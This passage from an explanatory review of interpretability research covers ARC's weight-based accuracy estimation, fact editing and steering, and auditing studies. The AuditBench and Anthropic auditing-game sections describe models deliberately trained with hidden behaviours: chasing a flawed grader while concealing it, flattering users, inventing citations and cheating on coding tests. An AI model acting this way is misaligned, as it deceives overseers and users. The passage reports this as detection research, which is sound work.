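This figure is exact, but the number to compare it with is much less certain, because nobody measured how many bits of optimisation training had done. The researchers judge that 40 bits is plausible, since making the coefficients nearly equal probably took some optimisation, and they are fairly comfortable saying they fully understand the network.

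### From 32 weights to 432

Going through the regions one at a time doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially as the list of numbers gets longer. The surprise would soon exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights, which is the most optimisation training could have done.

The next network has 32 weights and takes three numbers as input, but it is already too deep for pure brute force. The researchers used approximate symmetries between its parts to reduce the number of checks. Their estimates were about as efficient as sampling, and they think they "more-or-less" understand it.

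The third network has 432 weights and 16 hidden neurons, and reads ten numbers. Here the researchers looked for features, and found that a few neurons do something easy to describe. Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. On the list 4, 9, 7 they behave approximately like this:

| After reading | Neuron 2 (largest before this number) | Neuron 4 (how much this number raised it) | Sum (largest so far) |
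|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Neuron 7 then computes how far the newest number falls short of the largest so far. In this case the result is 2. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the newest one, which is the 9. The largest remaining number is 7, so neuron 6 gives 0. The difference between the two outputs shows that the 9 was the largest number. A fifth neuron does the same calculation but leaves out a different number.

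The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that computes, for each of the ten positions, the largest number among the other nine. It is 99% accurate, while the trained network is 95.3% accurate. But the hand-built network needs 22 hidden neurons, and the researchers couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to it.

| Weights | Numbers read | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of hand-built version | Estimate from the weights compared with sampling |
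|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% | Much more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | About as efficient |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | No adequate estimate |

Rebuilding a network by hand is good evidence that the builder knows a method that works, but weaker evidence that the trained network uses that method, as with the two sorting programs in the first section. ARC does not claim that the 432-weight network uses it. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the small errors in the account of the first five grow as it is extended to more complicated neurons. Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem, which arises here with only 432 weights.

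ARC regards the explanation as incomplete because it doesn't lead to an adequate estimate of the accuracy. Its open challenge is to find a method that estimates the network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling. Since an estimate for one network could be right by chance, entrants have to average their error over many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights. ARC would count success on most of its larger networks as a major breakthrough, and thinks a full understanding would be even harder.

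Several readers attempted the challenge. One found that the activations of four neurons closely follow a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and on how long ago the largest appeared. Keane sorted the neurons into types such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", and later posted a longer analysis, though he wasn't sure that it met the requirements. ARC wanted an accuracy figure deduced from the weights, which a good description of what the neurons do doesn't by itself provide.

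### Networks that have learned nothing

ARC has made more progress on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a network made only of MLP layers for normally distributed inputs, without running the network. Starting from the input distribution, they calculate the means and covariances of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. They can also track higher-order quantities, called *cumulants*, which describe how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. Tracking more orders reduces the error but makes the calculation longer.

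For a fixed number of layers, they proved that the best version of their method beats sampling by a factor that grows with the width of the network. The proof covers a simpler class of activation functions than the one used in the experiments. With 256 neurons per layer, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

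They also tested rare events, the use ARC cares most about, by estimating how often an output neuron exceeds a high threshold. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The mechanistic method's relative error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that.

But a random network has no learned algorithm to explain, and the method has no good guarantees for trained networks. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, from one stage of training to the next, to be much harder.

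ARC then invited others to do better in a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, run with the platform AIcrowd (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average activations of its last layer within a fixed computing budget. The organisers allow any method, including sampling. In the first main phase, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the budget was enough for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs.

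The best documented entries in that phase ran the networks on carefully chosen inputs. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, describes one that scored 4.2 times better than plain random sampling. It used the same evenly spread set of input directions for every network, so the inputs did not depend on the weights. jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a participant's unofficial survey written with help from a language model, reports on an entry that used no samples. It had 77% less error than Wu and colleagues' third-order method on the same test networks, but nearly eight times the error of the best kind of structured sampling. The entry's score was about 2.6 times worse than plain sampling.

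Reading the weights did help in a smaller way. That entry also used a partial calculation from the weights to correct a sampled estimate, which reduced the error by about 18%. Another entrant proved, for an idealised network, that no fixed set of the same number of inputs, each given a non-negative weight, could do more than about 0.02% better than the best set in use. So future improvements will have to come from calculations that take less compute or from using information about the particular network.

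The depth of the networks probably explains much of this result. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error grows with the ratio of depth to width, raised to the highest order they track. That ratio was 1/8 in the first phase. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase, which closed to entries on 17 October 2026, used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, a ratio of 1/64. If the conjecture holds, the third-order method's error should fall by a factor of about 500, while the budget still allows about as many ordinary runs as before.

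### Beating sampling without understanding

Structured sampling can be more efficient than random sampling while treating the network as a black box, so efficiency alone doesn't show that a method explains anything. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* offer a separate discretionary prize, and express less interest in entries that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants. Human judges have to decide what counts as mechanistic because the word has no formal definition.

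ARC spent about a person-year looking for a purely mathematical property that could stand in for a definition of "mechanistic". With random sampling, the mean squared error after $N$ samples is proportional to $1/N$, and the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimate always does slightly better, so that its squared errors add up to a finite total. If that were true, researchers could have asked AI systems to search for any estimator with a finite total, in the hope that many of the results would be mechanistic.

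Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (4 December 2026) that a finite cumulative squared error is not always possible. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified with the proof checker Lean. It disproves a closely related conjecture and makes the main one very likely false. They had found estimators with a finite total for several problems, including the share of solutions to random logic puzzles, and they still sometimes use this property as a hint for AI systems. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only an estimate as good as sampling, but they consider it slight evidence against that principle.

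Surprise accounting doesn't close the gap either, because it requires knowing how many bits of optimisation training has done, and ARC had to guess that number even for a network with ten weights. The meaning of "understood" has also shifted, since a network could meet ARC's criterion without anyone being able to follow how it works. ARC wants an algorithm that produces these estimates for large networks automatically, and says that its approach is mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability".

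## Predicting and editing behaviour in practice

An estimate of a network's accuracy is not much help in predicting its response to a particular request or in changing its behaviour. For Sharkey and colleagues, the point of understanding a network is to predict and control it. This suggests another criterion, that people understand a network when their knowledge of its internals lets them predict what it will do and change it as they intend. The results of testing this matter even to people with no interest in how networks work. But people can also predict and change a model's behaviour without knowing anything about its internals, so success is good evidence of understanding only if simpler methods would have done worse.

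### What a fair test needs

Suppose a researcher studies a model that gives medical advice. She concludes that it recommends lower doses whenever a certain feature is active, and she thinks this feature represents elderly patients. A fair test of her explanation would meet four conditions:

- She writes down what will happen before she checks. Once she has seen the answers, she can probably find some feature that fits them.
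- She uses inputs unlike the ones she studied. If she found the feature with prompts that state the patient's age, she might try one that only mentions a great-grandchild's wedding.
- When she edits the model, for example by switching the feature off, she measures what else changes. Doses should stop depending on age, and answers about tax law should stay the same.
- Someone who never looks inside the model gets the same time and money for the same job. If that person can find the bias by asking about patients of twenty different ages, or remove it with one line of instructions, her explanation wasn't needed.

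### Failures foreseen from the inside

Wang, Variengien and colleagues used their 26-head account of how GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John" sentences to predict when the model would fail. According to the account, the model detects which name appears twice and picks the other one. They reasoned that it should make more mistakes if an irrelevant sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", repeated the correct name as well. With such a sentence added, the model preferred the wrong name about 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John in the same place did not increase the errors. Testing random distracting sentences might also have exposed this weakness, but the researchers knew from the account which name to repeat.

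Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes another case, in which an AI agent used interpretability tools on a model and hypothesized that the model recommends bottled water too often. The agent then tested this hypothesis with a new question, asking for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water. Anthropic chose this example to show the agent succeeding, so it doesn't indicate how often such predictions come true.

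### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and other teams try to discover it. Because the trainers know the answer, they can score the investigators. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the model had learned to seek high scores from the system that grades answers in training, even where that system was wrong, and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. The fourth team was the only one limited to talking to the model.

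Four teams are too few to show much, and the three winning teams had access to the model's training data as well as its internals. A team might find the objective by searching the data, without understanding the network.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic had its AI agents play it many times. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents working in parallel raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were both key to winning. It had also used this game while developing the agents, so they might do worse on a new one.

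AuditBench extends the game to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

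| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper AI | 58.0% |
| The model writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper AI | 53.2% |
| Opening words forced on the model's answer, chosen by a helper AI | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Without the helper AI to write varied prompts, they did no better than chat. The effect of tools that use internals depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models. On the easiest models to audit, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained more thoroughly against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points.

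Features from a sparse autoencoder clearly helped the agent investigate one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. Using chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about policy, and found the behaviour in 8 runs. However, two of the tools that only prompt the model each led to success in 15 runs.

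Some of the failures may have occurred because the investigating agents weren't capable enough to make good use of the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

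### Predicting one answer at a time

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) set a narrower task with an exact answer in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each with its own hidden rule for making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each input listed ten properties, and the rule used one to four of them. An AI agent saw ten inputs with the model's decisions and had to predict its decisions on other inputs. Some agents also received the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten inputs.

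A tool can look useful in such a test even when the agent could have just asked the model to explain itself. The researchers therefore trained some models to state their real rule, some to confidently state a false one, and some to give no explanation. The table shows the percentage of decisions the agents predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

| What the agent saw | Model gives no explanation | Model explains truthfully | Model explains falsely |
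|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Also the model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Also relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Also sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Also circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching estimates how much each property of the input pushed the model towards its answer. It was the only kind of tool here that helped when the model's own explanation was missing or false. A simpler gradient-based method of the same type helped slightly less. The gain is modest. A short program without any AI, designed with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, took a vote among trees that fitted the ten examples and scored between 76% and 79%.

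Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the tools failed. Relevance patching scores depended mainly on whether a property was part of the hidden rule. Scores from the logit lens, which reads a middle layer's activations as if they were the model's final output, depended much more on which property was being scored. It detected that the text mentioned a car's colour whether or not the model used colour to decide.

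These results may partly reflect damage to the test models. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that Pando's training had made the models worse at ordinary conversation and made their reasoning easy to distinguish from the original model's. They retrained 80 of the models using a gentler method and reran nine tools. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that had regained the most general ability. This is only a correlation, but it makes a poor score on a deliberately altered model weaker evidence against a tool.

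Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator look for strange responses and test what caused them. For example, Gemma-3-27B read a short function called `randomNum(max, min)` and said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when it actually returns values from 2 to 11. The parameter names had misled the model, which made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts but only once in 30 when the investigator renamed them `a` and `b`.

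The researchers then gave another AI a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour. They scored predictions only for changes with a clear result, where the behaviour became at least 50 percentage points more or less common, or shifted by no more than 15 points. Some predictors could use a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in plain English. None of the tools improved predictions about either of the two main models, and this was true for predictors from all three companies. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings for the tools, without success.

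Part of the reason resembles what Zhong and colleagues found. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The output of one plain-English tool explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. The test allowed only tools that read activations, because a predictor that could alter them might come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result is therefore no evidence against causal methods such as ablation.

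Karvonen and colleagues got better predictions another way, by training the models themselves on the results of earlier experiments to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved considerably, including on prompts from a source they had not trained on. So predictions of a model's behaviour can improve without any person learning how the model works.

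### Rewriting one fact

The best-known method for editing a fact is *rank-one model editing* (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, for instance, researchers would do the following:

1. Find where the fact seems to be stored. They run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and save its activations. They run it again with random noise added to the name, so that it no longer answers "Paris", and put back one saved activation at a time. Where "Paris" returns, the saved activation must carry information about the answer. For most facts, this pointed to MLP blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the name.
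2. Choose one of those MLP blocks. Its last weight matrix, $W$, turns an incoming list of numbers, the *key*, into an outgoing one, the *value*. They record the key $k_*$ that the matrix receives for the Eiffel Tower.
3. Use an optimiser to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome".
4. Change the matrix so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$, and other keys produce nearly the same values as before.

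The new matrix is

$$\hat W = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ describes the keys the matrix usually receives. If we multiply both sides by $k_*$, the fraction becomes 1 and the result is $v_*$, as intended. For any other key, the fraction measures its overlap with $k_*$, after an adjustment for how common each direction is. A key with a tenth of the overlap gets a tenth of the change. The added matrix has *rank one*, which means that it responds to a single direction in its input and writes a single direction to its output.

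Meng and colleagues tested whether an edited model gives the new answer when the question is reworded, and whether it leaves related facts unchanged. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, should still place other Paris landmarks in Paris. ROME did well on both tests. But its edits work in only one direction, so the same model may not mention the tower when asked about Rome's landmarks.

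Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether this showed that step 1 had found where the model keeps its facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). For each fact, they compared how strongly the tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit worked there. If edits succeed because they change the place where the fact is stored, they should work better in layers where the tracing result is stronger, but the two were almost unrelated. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers other than the ones usually edited, yet edits in the usual layers still worked. The researchers found some relationship in one of several other versions of the editing task, but even there the choice of layer predicted success much better than the tracing result did.

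### Removing features and adding them

Researchers have sometimes needed to interpret a network's features to edit its behaviour. In "Sparse Feature Circuits" (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier learned mostly to detect gender and identified the profession only 62% of the time on balanced data. The researchers found the autoencoder features that the classifier relied on, read examples of text that activated each one, and switched off those that seemed to be about gender. Accuracy rose to about 88%, and to 93% after they retrained the classifier without those features, which matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Switching off random features made no difference.

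The test is fair because the researchers fixed the classifier without balanced data, using their judgement about what each feature meant. Anyone with balanced data could have fixed it by ordinary training, but the method is for cases where nobody has such data.

Adding a feature is a form of *steering*, which means changing a model's activations while it runs to change what it writes. *AxBench* (2025) compares steering methods with simpler ones. A model has to follow an instruction, such as writing a poem, while including a given concept, such as baseball. Another AI rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent poem that never mentions baseball scores 0. Telling the model to include the concept worked much better than steering with sparse autoencoder features.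 It also beat LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a partial rebuttal, attributes part of the problem to the features' labels. Steering towards baseball won't work if the feature labelled "baseball" represents something else. Most labels come from a language model that has read examples of text on which the feature is active. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features with the tags people had put on posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They kept the 50 best matches among the features that seemed likely to affect the output, and chose a steering strength for each. Their features scored nearly as well as LoRA but still below prompting.

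The researchers chose concepts for which they had already found a good feature, so their method might do worse on a list that someone else had drawn up. They also point out that language models are trained to follow instructions, which gives prompting an unfair advantage in a scientific comparison. That unfairness doesn't matter to a user who only wants the model to write about a particular topic.

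### The emoticon edit

Bushnaq and colleagues tested their decomposition of a small model's weights in a similar way, by trying to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". They couldn't just make "o" likely after every colon, because colons have many other uses. In the decomposition, they had found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP block that respond to a colon or similar character when it starts an emoticon, and rarely otherwise. They chose one of the six and replaced the direction it writes with one that raises the score of "o".

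They measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on text in general. For comparison, they trained LoRAs to do the same job with as few side effects as possible. A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. A LoRA trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit did.

The edit worked, but ordinary training worked better when there was enough data. The comparison slightly favours LoRA, because the researchers used the subcomponent to find LoRA's training examples. Without the decomposition, they would have had to collect emoticons another way, though this would be easy. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They had also tried only one way of making the edit. They suggest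 that the method may be useful where correctly labelled data is hard to get, as it was for Marks and colleagues' classifier.

### Why an edit can work without understanding

The results of Hase and colleagues probably arise because every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit can insert a new answer at many points after the model has recognised the Eiffel Tower. A successful edit at one of these points doesn't show where the original answer came from. An optimiser chose the value that produces "Rome", so nobody had to know why that value works.

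An edit may succeed even when only a small part of the mechanism has been identified. Bushnaq and colleagues studied a model that continues "The princess lost" with "her". When they removed a single subcomponent in the last layer, the model's top prediction changed to "his". But when they looked for every subcomponent that mattered to the original prediction, they found 150, and even those did not fully account for it. They did not try to explain all of them.

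An edit can also fail even when the explanation behind it is right. In GPT-2 small, for example, knocking out the attention heads that copy the right name does little harm because backup heads take over. A researcher who knew about the backup heads would have expected this, so a better test of understanding is whether people can predict the result of an edit, including its side effects.

### Useful or complete?

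In December 2025, the researchers who had done much of this work disagreed publicly about its aims. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that trying to reverse-engineer whole networks had produced too little. They proposed choosing concrete problems that matter for AI safety and judging methods by measurable progress on them. They also recommended trying simple methods first, such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning, and using more complicated ones only where those fall short. By this standard, the AuditBench and AxBench results are good reasons to use methods other than sparse autoencoders for the tasks those benchmarks test.

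Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on weight-sparse models, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to debugging a program with print statements, which give a little information at a time and can mislead, and full understanding to using a debugger. Full understanding would matter most where outward behaviour can't distinguish between two hypotheses, such as whether a model is well-behaved or only pretending to be. He also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, and argues that people who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to stop working.

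Gao doesn't think the lack of an agreed definition of full understanding holds the field back. He writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so the field can make progress by passing stricter and stricter tests. In his sparse models, he says, circuits for tasks about as complex as the "Mary and John" one need about half a dozen small parts and often take only a day's work to understand. He hopes for a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, from which researchers could learn how to build the next one. He admits complete understanding may be impossible.

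One commenter on Gao's essay doubts that anyone can fully understand a network, because models absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold it all. Looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't help, because one would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Backup heads and heads that work against the right answer make even approximate arguments fragile. The commenter also asks how the goal would differ from the pragmatic one if it were reduced to somewhat more reliable answers.

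Another commenter argued for keeping the goals apart because many practical safety methods find a warning sign inside a model and then train or select against it, which can produce models that behave just as badly without showing the sign. Someone who understood the cause of the bad behaviour could correct it directly. Nanda's side could reply that this advantage is still hypothetical, since nobody understands a large model in that way.

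The tests in this section can't settle the argument, because none of the tools they compare came close to providing a complete explanation of the model. They do show that the tools available in 2026 seldom beat simple methods at tasks where simple methods are possible. Gao's case depends on tasks where simple methods may not be possible, such as detecting a model that behaves well only when it is being watched. Auditing games are meant to imitate such tasks, but their designers have to plant a behaviour they already know how to describe.

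Another proposal is to aim for debugging with formal guarantees over limited sets of inputs. Engineers would trace a failure to a particular mechanism, change the mechanism, and then prove that the failure can't occur for any input in a defined set and that the model's other behaviour on that set hasn't changed. Similarly, software engineers can't prove that a web browser will never crash, but they can prove that one of its routines never writes to memory it shouldn't. Within the chosen set, such a proof would fully meet the demand for measured side effects. It would also remove the need to find a single correct explanation, since any explanation that supports the proof would do.

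Proving how a network behaves across a whole set of inputs would be hard. Gross and colleagues' shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy far below the true one, even for networks that only had to find the largest of four numbers. Someone would also have to define the set of inputs precisely. That is possible for lists of numbers or short strings of brackets, but nobody has a formal description of all the ways a person might ask a chatbot for help with a crime.

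## How the chosen criterion changes the measured delay after release

How long researchers take to understand a language model after its release depends on which test counts as understanding. For GPT-2 small, released in 2019, they met one test after 45 months and another after 60, but they have not yet met the strictest tests.

### Defining the lag

Suppose a developer releases a model $M$ on date $r(M)$. A criterion $c$ gives each explanation $E$ of the model a score, $c(E, M)$, and $\theta$ is the score at which people agree to call the model understood. If $t(E)$ is the date on which someone published $E$, the lag is

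$$\text{lag}(M, c, \theta) = \min\{\,t(E) : c(E, M) \ge \theta\,\} - r(M)$$

In words, it is the earliest date on which some published explanation scores at least $\theta$, minus the release date.

Raising $\theta$ can never shorten the lag. Any explanation that scores at least 99% also scores at least 95%, so a higher threshold can only remove qualifying explanations, which can't make the earliest qualifying date any earlier.

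Joseph Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, published autoencoders for the activations that enter each of the model's 12 layers. GPT-2 small has a loss of about 3.3. With one layer's activations replaced by a reconstruction, the loss was between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. A uniform guess over this model's vocabulary has a loss of 10.82, so the worst layer recovered

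$$\frac{10.82 - 3.57}{10.82 - 3.3} \approx 96\%$$

In February 2024, these autoencoders met a criterion of 95% at every layer, with layers replaced one at a time. Under a 99% criterion, only the first few layers pass, and the delay continues until someone trains better autoencoders.

Raising the threshold sometimes doesn't change the measured delay. Wang and colleagues published their 26-head circuit for "Mary and John" sentences, which scored 87%, together with a simpler one that scored about 97%, so the delay is the same for thresholds of 85% and 95%.

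The rule covers only a change of threshold, whereas changing the criterion can move the date in either direction. In June 2024, GPT-4 met the criterion of 95% of the loss recovered at one layer, but with the same autoencoder it fell far short of matching the loss of a model trained with half its pretraining compute.

If no explanation has reached the threshold, we know only that the lag is at least as long as the time since release. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that those patients lived at least until the end of the trial, and leaving them out of the average would make survival look shorter than it is.

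A lag that seemed to have ended can also resume. In the discussion of Bloom's autoencoders, another researcher measured a loss of 6.45 for a layer where Bloom had reported 3.33. The results differed because Bloom had trained and tested on passages of 128 tokens, and the autoencoders worked badly beyond that length. On longer passages that layer recovered only about 58% of the loss, so an endpoint that included them was never met.

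The same thing happened to the 26-head circuit, whose 87% holds for mean ablation but falls below 50% with some other methods. Under a criterion of 80% with every standard ablation, the end date would have been November 2022 until *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* appeared in 2024, and there would have been no end date after that. *Position* (2026) audits ten interpretability papers, including the one on this circuit, and argues that researchers must disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. Readers could then see in advance what kind of finding would cancel an end date.

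Even a correct score takes time to confirm, and it takes longer when the score is close to the threshold. He et al. show that the data needed to certify a claim about a circuit grows with the inverse square of the distance between its score and the threshold. If the threshold is 90%, a circuit that truly scores 91% needs about 25 times as much data as one that scores 95%. They suggest that researchers estimate this amount in a pilot study, then register the claim and the planned amount of data before testing, as is done for clinical trials. This doesn't settle where the threshold should be, and Barez et al. acknowledge that thresholds for interpretability methods may lack any theoretical basis and will need calibrating against experience.

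### Five models and five endpoints

The table below gives the lag in months for five models. The five endpoints are:

- **Interpretable features.** Someone publishes sparse features of the model, many of which people can name.
- **A tested circuit.** Someone explains one behaviour with a circuit and checks it by intervening on the model.
- **Stated loss or compute recovered.** Someone replaces at least one layer's activations and reports how much worse the model gets. Any figure counts.
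- **Majority of inputs.** Someone explains the model's behaviour on more than half of a sample of prompts.
- **Full account.** Someone explains the whole model.

For endpoints that nobody is known to have reached, the figure is the time from release to 5 December 2026.

| Model and release date | Interpretable features | Tested circuit | Stated loss or compute recovered | Majority of inputs | Full account |
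|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 14 February 2019 | 2 February 2024: 60 | 1 November 2022: 45 | 2 February 2024: 60 | Not reached: over 93 | Not reached: over 93 |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 6 June 2024: 15 | Not reached: over 44 | 6 June 2024: 15 | Not reached: over 44 | Not reached: over 44 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, March 2024 | May 2024: 2 to 3 | Not reached: about 33 so far | Not reached: about 33 so far | Not reached: about 33 so far | Not reached: about 33 so far |
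| Claude 3.5 Haiku, October 2024 | March 2025: 5 | March 2025: 5 | Not reached: over 25 | Not reached: over 25 | Not reached: over 25 |
| Qwen 3 4B, April 2025 | Unclear | 2026 or earlier: 19 at most | Unclear | Not reached: over 19 | Not reached: over 19 |

The first row starts with OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2 but released only a "much smaller model", now called GPT-2 small. OpenAI published GPT-4's features on 6 June 2024. The blogger Simon Willison (2024) noted the same day that Anthropic had announced features for Claude 3 Sonnet a few weeks earlier. The circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku are the attribution graphs that Lindsey and colleagues tested. The circuit in Qwen 3 4B is the one Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle found for telling living things from non-living ones. Qwen 3 4B has open weights that anyone can study, so it is hard to say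 who first found features in it.

Any date in the table could be too late, and any "not reached" entry could be wrong, because someone may have published a result that few people noticed. But the last two columns are unlikely to change. Lindsey and colleagues came closest to explaining most inputs, roughly estimating that their graphs were satisfying for a quarter of the prompts they tried. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for the other four models, so "not reached" partly means that nobody has counted. Researchers don't have a full account of even ARC's network of 432 weights, let alone GPT-2 small, which has 124 million.

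Models don't reach the endpoints in the same order. GPT-2 small had a tested circuit 15 months before it had published sparse features, while GPT-4 has features but no published circuit. The loss-recovered column is also easier to satisfy than it looks, because a poor score counts as much as a good one.

Averaging only the finished lags would understate the delay. Two of the four models have a dated first circuit, published 45 and 5 months after release, an average of 25 months. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet have gone at least 44 and 33 months without one. Including them raises the average to at least about 32 months, and if nobody ever publishes a circuit for GPT-4, the average is undefined.

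### What the months leave out

The delay in the first column falls from 60 months for GPT-2 small to 15 for GPT-4 and under six for the two Claude models. Much of this drop is because researchers now have the method before the model comes out. The delay for GPT-2 small was five years because people had yet to develop the technique, not because the model's features were hard to find. Bloom trained an autoencoder with about 25,000 features in roughly three hours, after a slower version had taken 20 hours the week before. A fairer measure of difficulty would start the clock at the model's release or the method's arrival, whichever came later. This would make GPT-2 small's delay much shorter and reduce the apparent speed-up.

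Researchers publish a finding after they discover it, sometimes months later, because they have to check it and write it up first. A company may also prefer to keep a result private. By contrast, Goodfire's researchers first described their 67-million-parameter model in the same paper that explained its weights. If the criterion is a stated share of compute recovered, the measured delay for that model is zero, regardless of how long the work took.

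Developers also have their models before anyone else does, so the 15 months for GPT-4 exclude whatever time OpenAI's researchers had with it before its release. Researchers elsewhere could not start the same work, because OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights. With *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, OpenAI published its code, its autoencoders for open models, and a tool for browsing features. The tool shows GPT-4's features, but people outside OpenAI can't run the model with a feature switched off to check whether its label is right. OpenAI itself wrote in *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* that many of the features were still hard to interpret and that it had no good way to check interpretations.

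Public access affects how reliable an end date is. An outsider found the problem with Bloom's autoencoders on longer texts because anyone could download both the autoencoders and the model. A similar flaw in an explanation of a private model might stay hidden, so measured delays for private models are less likely to be revoked even if the explanations are no better.

Researchers also don't spread their attention evenly. Bloom chose GPT-2 small partly because so many others had studied it, while admitting that it isn't very capable. The same winter, another team in the same training programme for new researchers produced *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, with autoencoders for the model's attention layers that often recovered more than 80% of the loss. Less popular or less accessible models may go unexplained because nobody has tried to explain them. Developers also move on to newer models.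 Anthropic published features for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, but its major study of circuits ten months later was about Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet from public service in July 2025, 16 months after releasing it. By then it had reached one of the five endpoints. The table keeps counting after retirement because Anthropic's researchers could in principle go on studying the model. But someone who wants explanations to protect a model's users might stop counting at retirement, and record that Claude 3 Sonnet was never understood while it was in service. People can still learn about neural networks from an explanation found after a model retires, but it comes too late to warn that model's users.

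### Whether some endpoints are out of reach

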